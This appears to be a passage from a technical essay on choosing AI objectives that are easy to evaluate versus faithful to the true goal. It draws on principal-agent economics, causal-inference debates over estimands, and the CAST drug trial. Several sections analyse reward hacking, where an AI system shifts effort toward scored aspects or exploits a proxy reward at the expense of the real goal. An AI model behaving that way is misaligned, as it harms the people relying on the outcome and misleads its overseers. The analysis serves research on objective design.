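If the evaluator is fixed, raising $\beta$ can never raise the return. The proof takes a few lines. Let $f$ be a policy's return and $g$ its squared evaluation error. Suppose policy 1 is best at $\beta_1$ and policy 2 is best at a larger value, $\beta_2$. Then

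$$f_1-\beta_1g_1\ge f_2-\beta_1g_2,\qquad f_2-\beta_2g_2\ge f_1-\beta_2g_1$$

Adding these and cancelling gives $(\beta_2-\beta_1)(g_1-g_2)\ge 0$, so policy 2's error is no higher than policy 1's. The left-hand inequality then gives $f_1-f_2\ge\beta_1(g_1-g_2)\ge 0$, so policy 2's return is no higher either.

For example, suppose three policies have returns of 10, 8 and 5 and squared errors of 4, 1 and 0. With $\beta=0$, the policy with a return of 10 ranks first. With $\beta=1$, the scores are 6, 7 and 5, so the policy with a return of 8 ranks first. With $\beta=4$, the scores are −6, 4 and 5, and the policy with the lowest return ranks first because its return is perfectly predictable.

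The result is very general, which limits what we can learn from it about evaluability. The proof would also work if $g$ measured a policy's electricity use, because adding a second criterion to any maximisation cannot improve the result on the first. The proof also doesn't show how large the loss is, and the loss is zero if the policy with the highest return is also the easiest to evaluate.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested for a real loss in three simple video games. They trained an evaluator on policies from an ordinary training run, froze it, and then trained new policies against it. Larger values of $\beta$ consistently reduced both the evaluation error and the return. Their explanation is that a policy can reduce a frozen evaluator's error only by moving towards behaviour that the evaluator happens to judge accurately, even if better behaviour is available.

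The loss nearly disappeared when the evaluator went on learning alongside the policy. In three simulated robot tasks, Deshmukh and colleagues compared this method with standard training followed by standard off-policy evaluation, averaging over 20 training runs:

| Task | Return relative to standard training | Evaluation error, learned evaluator | Evaluation error, best standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
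| HalfCheetah | 1.052 | 4.18 | 5.28 |
| Reacher | 1.000 | 13.90 | 35.30 |
| Ant | 0.999 | 16.47 | 15.80 |

The difference on Ant is far smaller than its margin of error. The method also worked when the test differed from the real task. In a navigation problem with obstacles, the test consisted only of short runs in an open field, where each step was twice as long. The method still had a lower error than the standard methods, and its policy's return was not clearly different from that of a policy trained the standard way.

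A hospital could not easily use this remedy. The evaluator learns by comparing its predictions with the returns the current policy earns in the real task. In the video games, each update used 6,400 steps of real play and only 50 steps of the short test. A hospital would have to try each version of the policy on patients, which is what it wanted to avoid. If the hospital's goal is quality of life after discharge and nobody records that, the evaluator has no true return to learn from and would learn only to predict the proxy.

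The method also takes the objective as given. But the proof is not specific to policies, so $f$ could instead be the fidelity of an objective and $g$ the difficulty of evaluating it. A designer who knows the fidelity of every candidate objective can therefore never gain fidelity by caring more about evaluability. Designers rarely know how faithful each candidate is, and for them the loss of fidelity depends on whether evaluable objectives tend to be faithful.

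### Picking the most evaluable of ten objectives

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on that tendency. Suppose a designer has ten candidate objectives. Each has a fidelity $F$ and an evaluability $E$, both following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is $\rho$. The designer cannot observe fidelity and picks the most evaluable candidate. The highest of ten draws from such a bell curve averages about 1.54, and an objective's expected fidelity is $\rho$ times its evaluability, so

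$$\mathbb{E}[F_{\text{chosen}}]\approx 1.54\,\rho$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | Expected fidelity of the choice | Percentile of an objective with that fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.77 | 22nd |
| 0 | 0 | 50th |
| +0.5 | +0.77 | 78th |

Whether choosing objectives by evaluability does worse than choosing at random thus depends on the sign of an empirical correlation, $\rho$, which no theorem determines. It could plausibly be negative, because the outcomes that matter most to patients often come late or go unrecorded. It could also be positive, because an outcome that depends on many things besides treatment can be both hard to evaluate and a poor objective, as Yousuf and colleagues argued about mortality.

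Random choice is a low standard, however. Suppose the designer rates each candidate's fidelity, and these ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with actual fidelity. Picking the highest-rated candidate gives an expected fidelity of 0.92. If $\rho$ is 0.5, picking the most evaluable candidate instead lowers this to 0.77, even though evaluable objectives tend to be faithful. The switch helps only if evaluability correlates more strongly with fidelity than the designer's ratings do.

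A minimum standard of evaluability can lower expected fidelity even when $\rho$ is zero. If the designer could identify the most faithful of ten objectives, its expected fidelity would be 1.54. If five of the ten fail the standard for reasons unrelated to fidelity, the best of the remaining five has an expected fidelity of 1.16. The loss of 0.38 comes only from having fewer options, and the error has no particular direction.

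The correlation can also change as designers narrow down their options. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) notes that research on online experiments has long traded sensitivity off against directionality, and that selecting candidates on the sum of two quantities can itself create a negative relationship between them, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. In the illustration, suppose $F$ and $E$ are unrelated, and a committee discards every objective for which $F+E$ is below zero. Among the remaining objectives, the correlation is about −0.47, because an objective with low fidelity needed high evaluability to be kept. The average fidelity of these objectives is 0.56, but one with an evaluability of 1.5 has an expected fidelity of only 0.14. A designer who looks only at a shortlist could therefore find a trade-off that does not exist among objectives in general.

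None of this counts the benefit of precision, which can justify some loss of fidelity. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation* (2025) models repeated adjustments to a system on the basis of noisy measurements. With the true metric as a guide, the system ends up scattered around the best setting with some variance $v$. A proxy has its optimum at a distance $\mu$ from the best setting, but its signal-to-noise ratio is $\gamma$ times as high. Following the proxy gives a better final result if

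$$\mu^2<v\left(1-\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)$$

If $v=1$, doubling the signal-to-noise ratio justifies a distance of up to 0.71, and even a perfectly precise proxy justifies a distance of at most 1. The case for an evaluable proxy is therefore strong when the proxy is nearly right and the true metric is very noisy, but a designer needs some idea of $\mu$ to know whether the condition holds.

### Rewarding the task that is easy to measure

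An objective's fidelity, treated as fixed so far, also depends in practice on how the system responds to being rewarded. Economists have studied this for human workers, most influentially in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer pays a worker who divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others.

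Their main example is paying teachers for their students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills, but a school also wants teachers to encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which it cannot measure. If only basic skills earn a bonus, the best bonus rate is

$$\alpha=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\left(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

$B_1$ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more effort on creative thinking. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it, and $C_{12}$ measures how much more tiring each task becomes as the teacher does more of the other. $r$ is the teacher's aversion to risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the test scores.

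Take a teacher on a fixed salary who spends 10 hours a week on each task, and let $C_{11}=C_{22}=1$ and $C_{12}=0.5$. Assume for now that the tests are perfectly accurate. With a suitable cost function, a bonus of 3 per hour's worth of test results raises the time on basic skills to 14 hours and cuts the time on creative thinking to 8. Whether this is good for the school depends on what the lost hours were worth:

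- If an hour of either task is worth 6, the school gains 24 and loses 12. The teacher's extra effort costs 6, so the net gain is 6, and 3 is the best possible bonus.
- If an hour of creative thinking is worth 12, the gain and the loss are both 24 before counting the extra effort. The best bonus is zero, although the tests are perfectly accurate and basic skills are valuable.
- If an hour of creative thinking is worth more than 12, the formula gives a negative bonus, which would penalise good test results.

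The accuracy of the tests still affects the best bonus. If both tasks are worth 6, noise that makes $r\sigma^2=4$ lowers it from 3 to 0.75, so a sensible employer puts more weight on precise measures, other things being equal. The best bonus also depends on how the tasks interact. If teaching basic skills makes creative work easier, so that $C_{12}=-0.5$, the best bonus with accurate tests is 9, because rewarding the measured task now increases effort on both. As in the illustration with ten objectives, the sign of one quantity in the model determines whether favouring the measurable does damage.

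Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more extreme case, a home-remodelling contract. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The contractor can shift effort freely between punctuality and quality, so any bonus for punctuality would draw all of it away from quality. They prove that a fixed wage is best, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that AI designers should likewise sometimes leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward because other important outcomes cannot be included.

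The analogy is imperfect, because a fixed wage works only if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume they will. When a system is trained by trial and error, a constant reward does not favour any action over another, though the simulated robot that learned to hop from zero reward shows that good data can sometimes make up for this. A closer equivalent of weak incentives is a penalty for moving too far from an existing policy, which developers sometimes use when training language models.

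They also propose giving the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. Similarly, a hospital could let an AI system keep oxygen levels within a set range and leave weaning to clinicians, if the two tasks do not affect each other much.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, go further, arguing that distortion is inevitable in AI systems. They assume that an evaluation covers fewer aspects of quality than people care about, and that the system has a fixed budget of effort. Its behaviour responds to the evaluation with weight $\lambda$ and to the designer's real goal with weight $1-\lambda$. They prove that the system never puts more effort into unevaluated aspects than it would if it fully shared the designer's goal, and that the overall result is strictly worse.

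The size of the loss varies widely. Suppose people care equally about two aspects, an evaluation scores one of them with the correct weight, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. With 100 units of effort, the ideal split is even. If $\lambda=0.5$, the system spends 80 units on the scored aspect and 20 on the other, and total quality is about 5% below the ideal. If $\lambda=0.9$, the split is 99 to 1 and the loss is about 23%.

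More important for the choice between objectives, the proof compares the system with one that fully shares the designer's goal, which nobody knows how to build, so it does not show that a less evaluable objective would have done better. The proof also assumes a fixed budget, so effort on a scored aspect must come at another's expense. Wang and Huang concede that the distortion shrinks when work on one aspect also improves another, but maintain that some remains as long as an unscored aspect is imperfectly correlated with the scored ones. That is plausible for most real tasks, but it gives little indication of how large the distortion would be.

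Some evidence on how people choose measures in practice comes from car dealerships. Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2007), in *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives*, surveyed managers at 326 dealerships about the measures that determined their bonuses. Dealerships paid larger bonuses on measures that managers rated as less affected by outside factors, and a one-point improvement on a five-point scale was associated with about $8,200 more. Precision was not the only consideration, since the same improvement was associated with about $11,300 more for encouraging cooperation and $8,800 more for resistance to manipulation. Where dealerships put more emphasis on customer service, formula bonuses were smaller, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict.

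However, measures that encouraged a short-term focus did not carry smaller bonuses, and no dealership in the sample had a formula bonus for customer satisfaction. The owners seem to have noticed some distortions and tolerated others. The results are correlations that rely on managers' subjective ratings, but they suggest that a designer who picks the most precise measure and ignores everything else is an extreme case.

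It may also help to start with an agent biased towards the goal that is harder to measure. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, show that investors who care about both profit and social impact may do best to hire a manager biased towards impact, which is harder to measure than profit. The investors can then offer strong rewards for profit without distorting the manager's decisions. An AI developer might do something similar by starting with a policy that already gives extra weight to the unmeasured goal, if training does not remove that tendency.

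### Choosing an objective and optimising it hard

A hospital can use a proxy to compare two existing protocols, or it can train a system for millions of steps to maximise the same proxy. A proxy that is adequate for the comparison may be dangerous as a training target, because training selects for any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour nobody considered when choosing the proxy.

The bell-curve model cannot represent this danger. If policies' proxy scores have a correlation of 0.5 with their true value, the best-scoring of 10 policies has an expected true value of 0.77, and the best-scoring of 1,000 has one of 1.62. Harder selection always helps in this model because the relationship between proxy and goal stays the same at the extremes.

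*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple case in which a small error in a proxy reward leads to the wrong behaviour. A system can reach a terminal goal worth a large reward $M$, but it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. It can also wait at an instrumental goal, which is a step towards the terminal goal but has no comparable reward of its own. The proxy is correct except that it adds a small reward, $M/20$, for being at the instrumental goal. The policy with the highest average proxy reward stays there forever and never collects $M$. Someone who compared only the rewards for individual states might see nothing seriously wrong with the proxy, because it still ranks the terminal goal far above the instrumental goal.

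Errors in a proxy can also be harmless. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement. A model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and training raises the probability of those that score above its current average. In the simplest version of their setting, the score that determines an answer's probability changes at the rate

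$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ is its proxy reward, and $V$ is the average proxy reward of the model's answers. An error in $r(y)$ therefore does little harm if the model hardly ever gives that answer. It usually does little harm, too, if the incorrect reward is below the initial average, since training pushes the answer's probability down regardless of exactly how low the reward is. The exception is an answer that was really the best one.

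Some errors in a proxy reward even speed up training. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and 30%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the mediocre answer's score initially grows about 26 times as fast as the best answer's. Training on the true reward can then get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 avoids this, and Shang and colleagues prove that the time it saves can be arbitrarily large. A proxy can also slow training down by giving a bad but common answer a middling reward, even if the best answer still gets the highest reward. If the bad answer gets a higher reward than the best one, the result can be reward hacking.

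The guarantee for rare answers weakens quickly as training goes on. It covers an error only if the error's initial probability is below a threshold, which shrinks in proportion to $e^{-10B^2T}$, where $T$ is training time and $B$ is the largest size of the features that describe the answers. If $B=1$, moving from $T=1$ to $T=2$ makes the threshold about 22,000 times smaller. This is only a sufficient condition, so errors may stay harmless for much longer, but the result fits the general point that a proxy's safety depends on how hard the system optimises it.

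If similar reasoning applies to treatment policies that start from clinical practice, wrong rewards for rare treatments would do little damage, but wrong rewards for common ones could hinder a policy's improvement. Shang and colleagues' theory covers a single prompt, a simplified model and exact gradients, so extending it to hospital records is speculative.

They also tested how well people can predict which proxy will work. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, which are learned proxies for human preferences, and used a separate reward model to stand in for the true goal. The usual measure of a reward model's quality is how often it ranks answers correctly. A version of this measure that ignores probably harmless errors typically predicted better which proxy would improve the language model most. Even so, the correlation stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it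 was negative. A proxy's value also depended on the model being trained, so a designer cannot fully judge how well an objective represents the true goal before knowing which system will optimise it, from what starting point, and for how long.

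## The statistical debate over changing the question to fit the data

Statisticians face a similar choice. Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a drug works, but the data contain little evidence about some of the patients it is meant for. The researcher can keep the question and accept an imprecise answer, or get a more precise answer by asking only about the patients for whom there is good evidence. This changes the study's estimand, which is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, including for whom and under what conditions. The drug's average effect in all patients with the disease is one estimand, and its average effect in the well-studied patients is another. If the drug works differently in different patients, even a perfect estimate of the second can be a bad estimate of the first.

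### The effect on people who respond to a lottery

Economists argued about this most openly around 2009, over a quantity called the local average treatment effect, or LATE. The standard example is Joshua Angrist's study of how serving in the Vietnam War affected men's later earnings. Simply comparing veterans with other men would be misleading because the two groups differed in other ways. But a lottery determined who was eligible for the draft, so Angrist could use it as an instrument, meaning something that changes who gets a treatment and affects the outcome in no other way.

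Imbens (2009), in *Better LATE Than Nothing*, divides the men into three types. Always-takers would volunteer whatever their lottery number, and never-takers would not serve in any case, perhaps because of poor health. Compliers would serve if the lottery made them eligible and otherwise stay at home. The lottery changes only the compliers' behaviour, so any difference in average earnings between eligible and ineligible men must come from them. With $Y$ for earnings, $D$ for serving and $Z$ for eligibility, the average effect on compliers is

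$$\text{LATE}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=0]}{\mathbb{E}[D\mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[D\mid Z=0]}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 35% of eligible men serve and 20% of ineligible men do, so 15% of men are compliers, who serve only if eligible. If eligible men earn $300 a year less on average, those 15% account for the whole difference, and service lowers their earnings by an average of $2,000 a year. This calculation assumes eligibility never deters a man who would otherwise volunteer. It also assumes the lottery affects earnings only through service, which would be false if men stayed in education to avoid the draft.

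The $2,000 is an average over a group of men whose members nobody can identify, since each man had only one lottery number. Applying it to all men requires a further assumption, traditionally that service affects everyone equally. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* calls this kind of assumption generally unrealistic, for instance because sicker patients may benefit more from a treatment.

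Deaton (2010), in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, objects to letting the available instrument determine what researchers estimate. He imagines the World Bank asking whether China should build more railway stations to reduce poverty. The government has designated some cities as an infrastructure zone, and a researcher uses that designation as an instrument. The resulting local average treatment effect (LATE) is the average effect in cities that built a station because of the designation. It is not the average over all cities, or even over the designated ones, and Deaton sees no reason to expect it to be what the Bank or the government needs.

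Normally a statistician defines the quantity of interest and then looks for a way to estimate it, but here the instrument determines the quantity. Deaton compares this to the old story of searching where the light is good, except that these researchers partly control the light, "choose to let it fall where it may", and then announce that whatever it shows is what they were looking for. He accepts that the effect is local, but objects that it averages over a set of cities that nobody described in advance. He adds that the differences between cities are what a policymaker most needs to understand.

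Heckman and Urzua (2009), in *Comparing IV With Structural Models*, give an example of what such an average can hide. The GED is an American test that gives people who left high school early a certificate equivalent to graduation. Making it easier attracts some people who would otherwise have no qualification, but also some who would otherwise have stayed at school and graduated. In Heckman and Urzua's simulation, an easier test moves 3.20% of the population from dropping out to the GED and 2.43% from graduating to the GED. The would-be dropouts gain 0.199 on average, and the would-be graduates lose 0.336. An analysis that uses the ease of the test as an instrument gives only the combined figure:

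$$\frac{3.20\times0.199-2.43\times0.336}{5.63}\approx-0.032$$

A policymaker who saw only −0.032 might conclude that the easier test makes hardly any difference, but seeing both parts might lead them to offer it only to people who had already left school.

Heckman and Urzua say that the instrumental method "often gains precision by asking narrower questions", a criticism that resembles the worry about evaluable AI objectives. They prefer to follow what they call Marschak's Maxim, after the economist Jacob Marschak, which is to decide on a well-posed question and then use the fewest assumptions that will answer it. They accept that the instrumental method is the right tool if the question is the average gain over people's next best alternative.

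Imbens, who introduced the LATE with Angrist in 1994, does not claim that compliers are the people researchers care about most, and he calls instrumental estimates "a distinct second best" to randomised experiments. But he argues that often nothing better is available. If poor health kept the never-takers out of the army, no data exist on how service would have affected their earnings. An estimate for all men would have to come from a model, and mixing it with the estimate for compliers would hide which part the evidence supports. Imbens prefers to report the LATE and, separately, any estimates for the whole population that the analyst is prepared to defend.

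He also questions the record of the alternative. In 1986, Robert LaLonde tested whether economists' statistical models, including a type Heckman had developed, could reproduce the results of a job-training experiment, and found that they could not do so reliably. Heckman and Urzua reply that this criticism applies to the models of the 1980s, and that newer ones rely on much weaker assumptions.

Deaton and Imbens disagree less fundamentally than it seems. Both accept that the LATE is often not the quantity of interest, but they disagree about whether it is still worth having. Sometimes it is the right quantity. If Congress were compensating men whom the draft had forced into service, the compliers would be the right group to study, but they would be the wrong group for predicting the effects of a future draft that took nearly everyone. The case for the LATE is weaker in medicine, because a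 doctor cannot tell whether a patient is a complier. Swanson and Hernán (2014) note that several researchers have doubted its usefulness for clinical and policy decisions.

Imbens defends the movement, but his main concern is that it may lead researchers to avoid important questions for which experiments are difficult, such as the effects of mergers or macroeconomic policy. This kind of displacement could shift the field towards questions that are easy to answer, even if every individual estimate were honest and correctly labelled.

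### Dropping the patients with too little evidence

With medical records, an analyst more often changes the estimand by removing or down-weighting patients for whom overlap is poor. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, turned what had been an informal habit into a procedure, and their title admits what it does. Let $e$ be the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives the treatment. If a group contains $n$ such patients and their outcomes have variance $\sigma^2$, the estimated effect in that group has variance

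$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,e(1-e)}$$

With $e=0.5$, this is $4\sigma^2/n$. With $e=0.02$, it is about $51\sigma^2/n$, because hardly anyone in the group received the treatment. Such a group can add so much noise that dropping it makes the overall estimate more precise, even though the sample shrinks. Crump and colleagues derive the cutoff that minimises the variance and find that dropping everyone whose probability of treatment is below 0.1 or above 0.9 usually works nearly as well.

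In data on a job-training programme, their optimal cutoff excluded 2,363 of 2,675 people. By their calculation, this made the variance about 160,000 times smaller than for the average effect in the whole sample. That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because most of the untrained people were very different from the trainees and few researchers wanted that average. Most wanted the average effect on the trainees, and the variance was 60% smaller than for that estimate.

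Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, replace the sharp cutoff with a gradual one. They weight each patient by the probability of having received the other option. If $e$ is the probability of treatment, a treated patient gets $1-e$ and an untreated patient gets $e$. Each kind of patient then counts in proportion to $e(1-e)$. The precision of the estimate for each kind of patient is also proportional to $e(1-e)$, so these overlap weights give the smallest variance of any weights in a broad class. They never exceed 1, whereas the usual importance weight for a treated patient with $e=0.02$ is 50.

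The precision can come at the cost of a wrong decision. Suppose a drug changes patients' recovery scores by different amounts in three equally large groups:

| Patients | True effect | Probability of treatment, $e$ | $e(1-e)$ | Share of overlap weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | +2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 52% |
| Mildly ill | 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 44% |
| Frail | −3 | 0.02 | 0.0196 | 4% |

The average effect in all patients is $(2+0-3)/3=-0.33$. The overlap-weighted average is

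$$\frac{0.25\times2+0.21\times0+0.0196\times(-3)}{0.25+0.21+0.0196}=+0.92$$

A hospital that must either give the drug to everyone or to no one should withhold it, but the overlap-weighted average points to giving it. With 100 patients in each group and a standard deviation of 3 in their scores, the three possible estimands compare as follows:

| Estimand | True value | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
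| All patients | −0.33 | 1.52 |
| Frail patients dropped | +1.00 | 0.87 |
| Overlap weights | +0.92 | 0.85 |

If each estimate equalled its true value, the hospital could certify a benefit under either substitute, while the estimate for all patients would be inconclusive. Only two of the 100 frail patients took the drug, so the records contain little evidence of the harm to them. With about 6,200 patients, the estimate for all patients would become clearly negative, but the overlap-weighted average would still be +0.92, with greater precision. Collecting more data can fix an imprecise estimate but not a mistaken choice of estimand.

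The population average can also be the wrong question, though. Doctors in the example almost never give the drug to frail patients, presumably because they know it is dangerous. Nobody is proposing to change that, so the decision concerns the patients on whom doctors are divided. An earlier version of the paper by Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014) lists "clinical equipoise" among its key words, the term for real uncertainty among doctors about which treatment is better. For a decision about those patients, +0.92 is much closer to the right figure than −0.33. Relying on −0.33 would deny severely ill patients a drug that helps them because it would harm people who were never going to get it.

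The reply depends on doctors having a good reason to avoid the treatment. If all three effects were reversed, the drug would harm the severely ill by 2 points and help the frail by 3. The average effect would be +0.33 in all patients and −0.92 with overlap weighting. All of the drug's benefit would go to the patients who almost never receive it, but the weights would stay the same because they are determined by the probabilities of treatment, which have not changed.

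Crump and colleagues give three justifications for dropping patients. They choose whom to drop without looking at outcomes, so they cannot pick the group with the most pleasing result. They define the remaining group by recorded characteristics, so a doctor can tell whether a patient belongs to it, which is impossible with compliers. And a precise estimate for part of the population may be enough to show that a drug harms somebody. They present this estimate as an addition to the one for the whole population, and acknowledge that it may generalise less well. Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) emphasise this limitation more, warning that dropping or down-weighting patients can make a study less useful to policymakers, whose populations include the people left out.

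These researchers at least announce the change, but others make it without noticing. A standard regression of recovery scores on treatment that adjusts for patient group also weights the groups by $e(1-e)$. In the example it would give +0.92, which many analysts would report as "the effect" of the drug. *Quantifying the Internal Validity of Weighted Estimands* (Poirier and Słoczyński, 2025) examines when a weighted average like this can be read as the average effect in some actual subpopulation. Here it can, but the subpopulation is odd, made up of all of the severely ill patients, 84% of the mildly ill and about 8% of the frail.

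### Keeping the original question

The economist Charles Manski's approach keeps the original estimand and reports the whole range of values that the data allow. In the example, a hospital might disregard the two frail patients who took the drug and assume only that the drug cannot change a frail patient's score by more than 5 points either way. If the effects in the other two groups are known, the average in all patients lies between $(2+0-5)/3=-1$ and $(2+0+5)/3=+2.33$. This range includes both harm and benefit, so it does not settle whether to give everyone the drug. Treating everyone is worthwhile only if frail patients lose less than 2 points on average. Doctors may already have a view on whether this is so, and a small trial in frail patients could test it.

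Imbens doesn't object to reporting such bounds, but he thinks they can omit important information. Suppose half of the patients assigned a drug in a trial refuse it, nobody else can get it, and the bounds on its average effect on survival run from −25 to +25 percentage points. Those bounds could arise whether the drug lowered survival by 12.5 points among the patients willing to take it or raised it by 12.5 points. (The probabilities in Imbens's footnote don't produce all of these figures, which instead follow if 37.5% of refusers survive in the harmful case and 62.5% in the beneficial one.) A health service would be much more inclined to adopt the drug in the beneficial case, so it should see the effect among willing patients as well as the bounds.

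Drug regulators have instead tried to set the order of the decisions. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for testing medicines, adopted a guideline called E9(R1). It requires trial planners to define the estimand before they choose a statistical method, by specifying the treatments, patients, outcome and summary measure, and how they will handle events such as a patient stopping the drug because of side effects. How they handle these events can change the answer a great deal. Prescribing a drug that many people stop taking may have a small effect, even if the effect would be large if everyone kept taking it, and a company might prefer to report the larger one. The issue also arises in trials of treatment targets, and researchers have reanalysed ACCORD, a large diabetes trial, under a different estimand.

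Under the guideline, planners who cannot find a reliable way to estimate the quantity they want can choose another, so evaluability still has some influence. But they must do this at the planning stage and put their choice in writing, where outsiders can compare it with the trial's purpose. A hospital choosing an AI objective could similarly write down the intended goal and the patients it concerns before anyone computes an effective sample size.

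It may also be possible to get more precision without changing the estimand. *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap* (Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative to the usual practice of switching to an estimand that the data can estimate more precisely. It starts from doubly robust estimators, which combine a model of who gets treated with a model of outcomes and, given enough data, are right if either model is right. Dropping patients with extreme probabilities of treatment removes this protection. In a simulation where only the outcome model was wrong, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 34% of the time when the cutoff for dropping patients was 0.1.

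Their method drops the same patients, then fits a simple curve to estimate what those patients would have contributed and adds that back. In the simulation, this restored the intervals' coverage to about 95%. They also reanalysed data on 401(k) plans, which are American retirement savings accounts. The standard estimate was that taking part in a plan reduced people's financial assets by $13,042, because two people with weights of about 31 and 98 dominated the calculation. The corrected estimate was a gain of $8,864, in line with earlier research. (The estimand that Ma and colleagues took such trouble to preserve here was itself a LATE.)

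The method narrowed the average width of the confidence bands from 68 deaths per 100,000 people to 17 in a study of whether expanding Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, reduced deaths. Ma and colleagues chose applications where poor overlap was a concern, and they expect smaller gains elsewhere. The method also assumes that the curve describes the dropped patients well, which is a substantial assumption when few of them received the treatment. Still, some researchers who change the question to gain precision may be giving up more than they need to.

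### Reporting an estimate and acting on an objective

Overlap weights change how much each patient contributes to the score, but not what counts as a good outcome for a patient. An AI system can usually make different decisions for different patients. In the example, maximising either the overlap-weighted score or the average score over all patients means giving the drug to severely ill patients and withholding it from frail ones, because multiplying a group's effect by a positive weight cannot change its sign. If the estimates are accurate, the choice between these estimands affects the decision only when every patient has to get the same one.

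Replacing the outcome is more dangerous, and the search for admissible rewards can do this because it changes how much each feature of a patient's condition counts. Suppose the hospital replaces the recovery score with a blood-pressure measure that the drug improves by 1 point in frail patients. A system that maximises this measure will give them the drug, and they will lose 3 points of recovery on average. Neither deciding separately for each group nor reweighting the groups prevents this, because the measure rewards the wrong treatment for frail patients however much they count. The statistical debate is mostly about whose outcomes to average, so it offers little reassurance when AI designers change the outcome itself.

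A researcher who drops frail patients can publish an estimate of +1.00 for everyone else and make no claim about the frail, but a deployed system still has to do something when a frail patient arrives. If its objective gives frail patients no weight, the objective's value is the same however the system treats them. If the system extrapolates from the other groups and gives all 300 patients the drug, a total gain of 200 points among the severely ill becomes an overall loss of 100. The hospital can avoid this by having the system refer frail patients to a doctor, much as the system for low blood pressure gave advice only where doctors had treated similar patients in different ways. The system then acts only on patients like those in its evaluation, and the argument for the overlap estimand applies.

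People who act on a published estimate can allow for differences between the people it describes and the people they are deciding about, though they can also forget to. Imbens imagines Californian officials considering smaller classes, with studies from Tennessee, Israel and Connecticut, none of which estimates the effect in California. He would have them weigh each study by how credible it is and how closely its setting resembles California's. A system trained to maximise a single objective makes no such allowances unless its designers build them in. Changing the objective is therefore most likely to do more damage than changing the estimand when the system acts without review, is applied to people outside the data, or maximises an outcome other than the one the hospital cares about.

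Acting on an objective can also remove the evidence that it was wrong. In the example, doctors give the drug to 2% of frail patients. If the hospital adopts a system that gives a drug only where the evidence of benefit is strong, that share may fall to zero. This would be an improvement if the drug harms frail patients. But if it helps them by 3 points, as in the reversed example, the hospital could not discover the mistake from later records, because they would include no frail patients who took the drug.

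## Randomised trials of antiarrhythmic drugs and HbA1c targets

A randomised trial can show that an objective was wrong when hospital records often cannot. Investigators assign treatments at random, so doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment do not distort the comparison. Random assignment also guarantees overlap, because every patient has a known probability of getting each option. To test a measured target, investigators pursue it aggressively in one group and less aggressively, or not at all, in the other, then count the outcomes that matter, such as deaths.

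Such a trial comes close to demonstrating displacement. If the only options are to treat or not to treat, a doctor following the proxy would choose whichever option improves it, and we can tell from the deaths in each group which option a doctor aiming for survival would have chosen. When the two choices differ, the difference in deaths is the harm caused by following the proxy.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested antiarrhythmic drugs, which suppress irregular heartbeats, in patients who had already reached the measured target on them. The diabetes trial ACCORD instead gave doctors a numerical target and let them decide how to pursue it.

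### Suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes these beats as a risk factor for sudden death and adds that nobody knew whether antiarrhythmic drugs reduced that risk. Doctors prescribed the drugs anyway, and according to Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, more than a quarter of a million Americans a year received encainide or flecainide to suppress irregular beats after a heart attack.

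Extra beats were also far easier to study than deaths, because a portable recorder can count them within a day. Suppose a drug suppresses them in 75% of patients, and 20% of untreated patients would show the same drop by chance. A trial with about ten patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the same chance of detecting an effect on deaths, a trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group if 3.5% of untreated patients died during the trial and the drug prevented a quarter of those deaths.

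The early research concentrated on extra heartbeats. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, describes a pilot study that began in 1982. It compared four drugs with placebo in 500 patients to find out whether any could reduce the extra beats effectively and safely. The full trial, which began enrolling patients in 1987, tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives.

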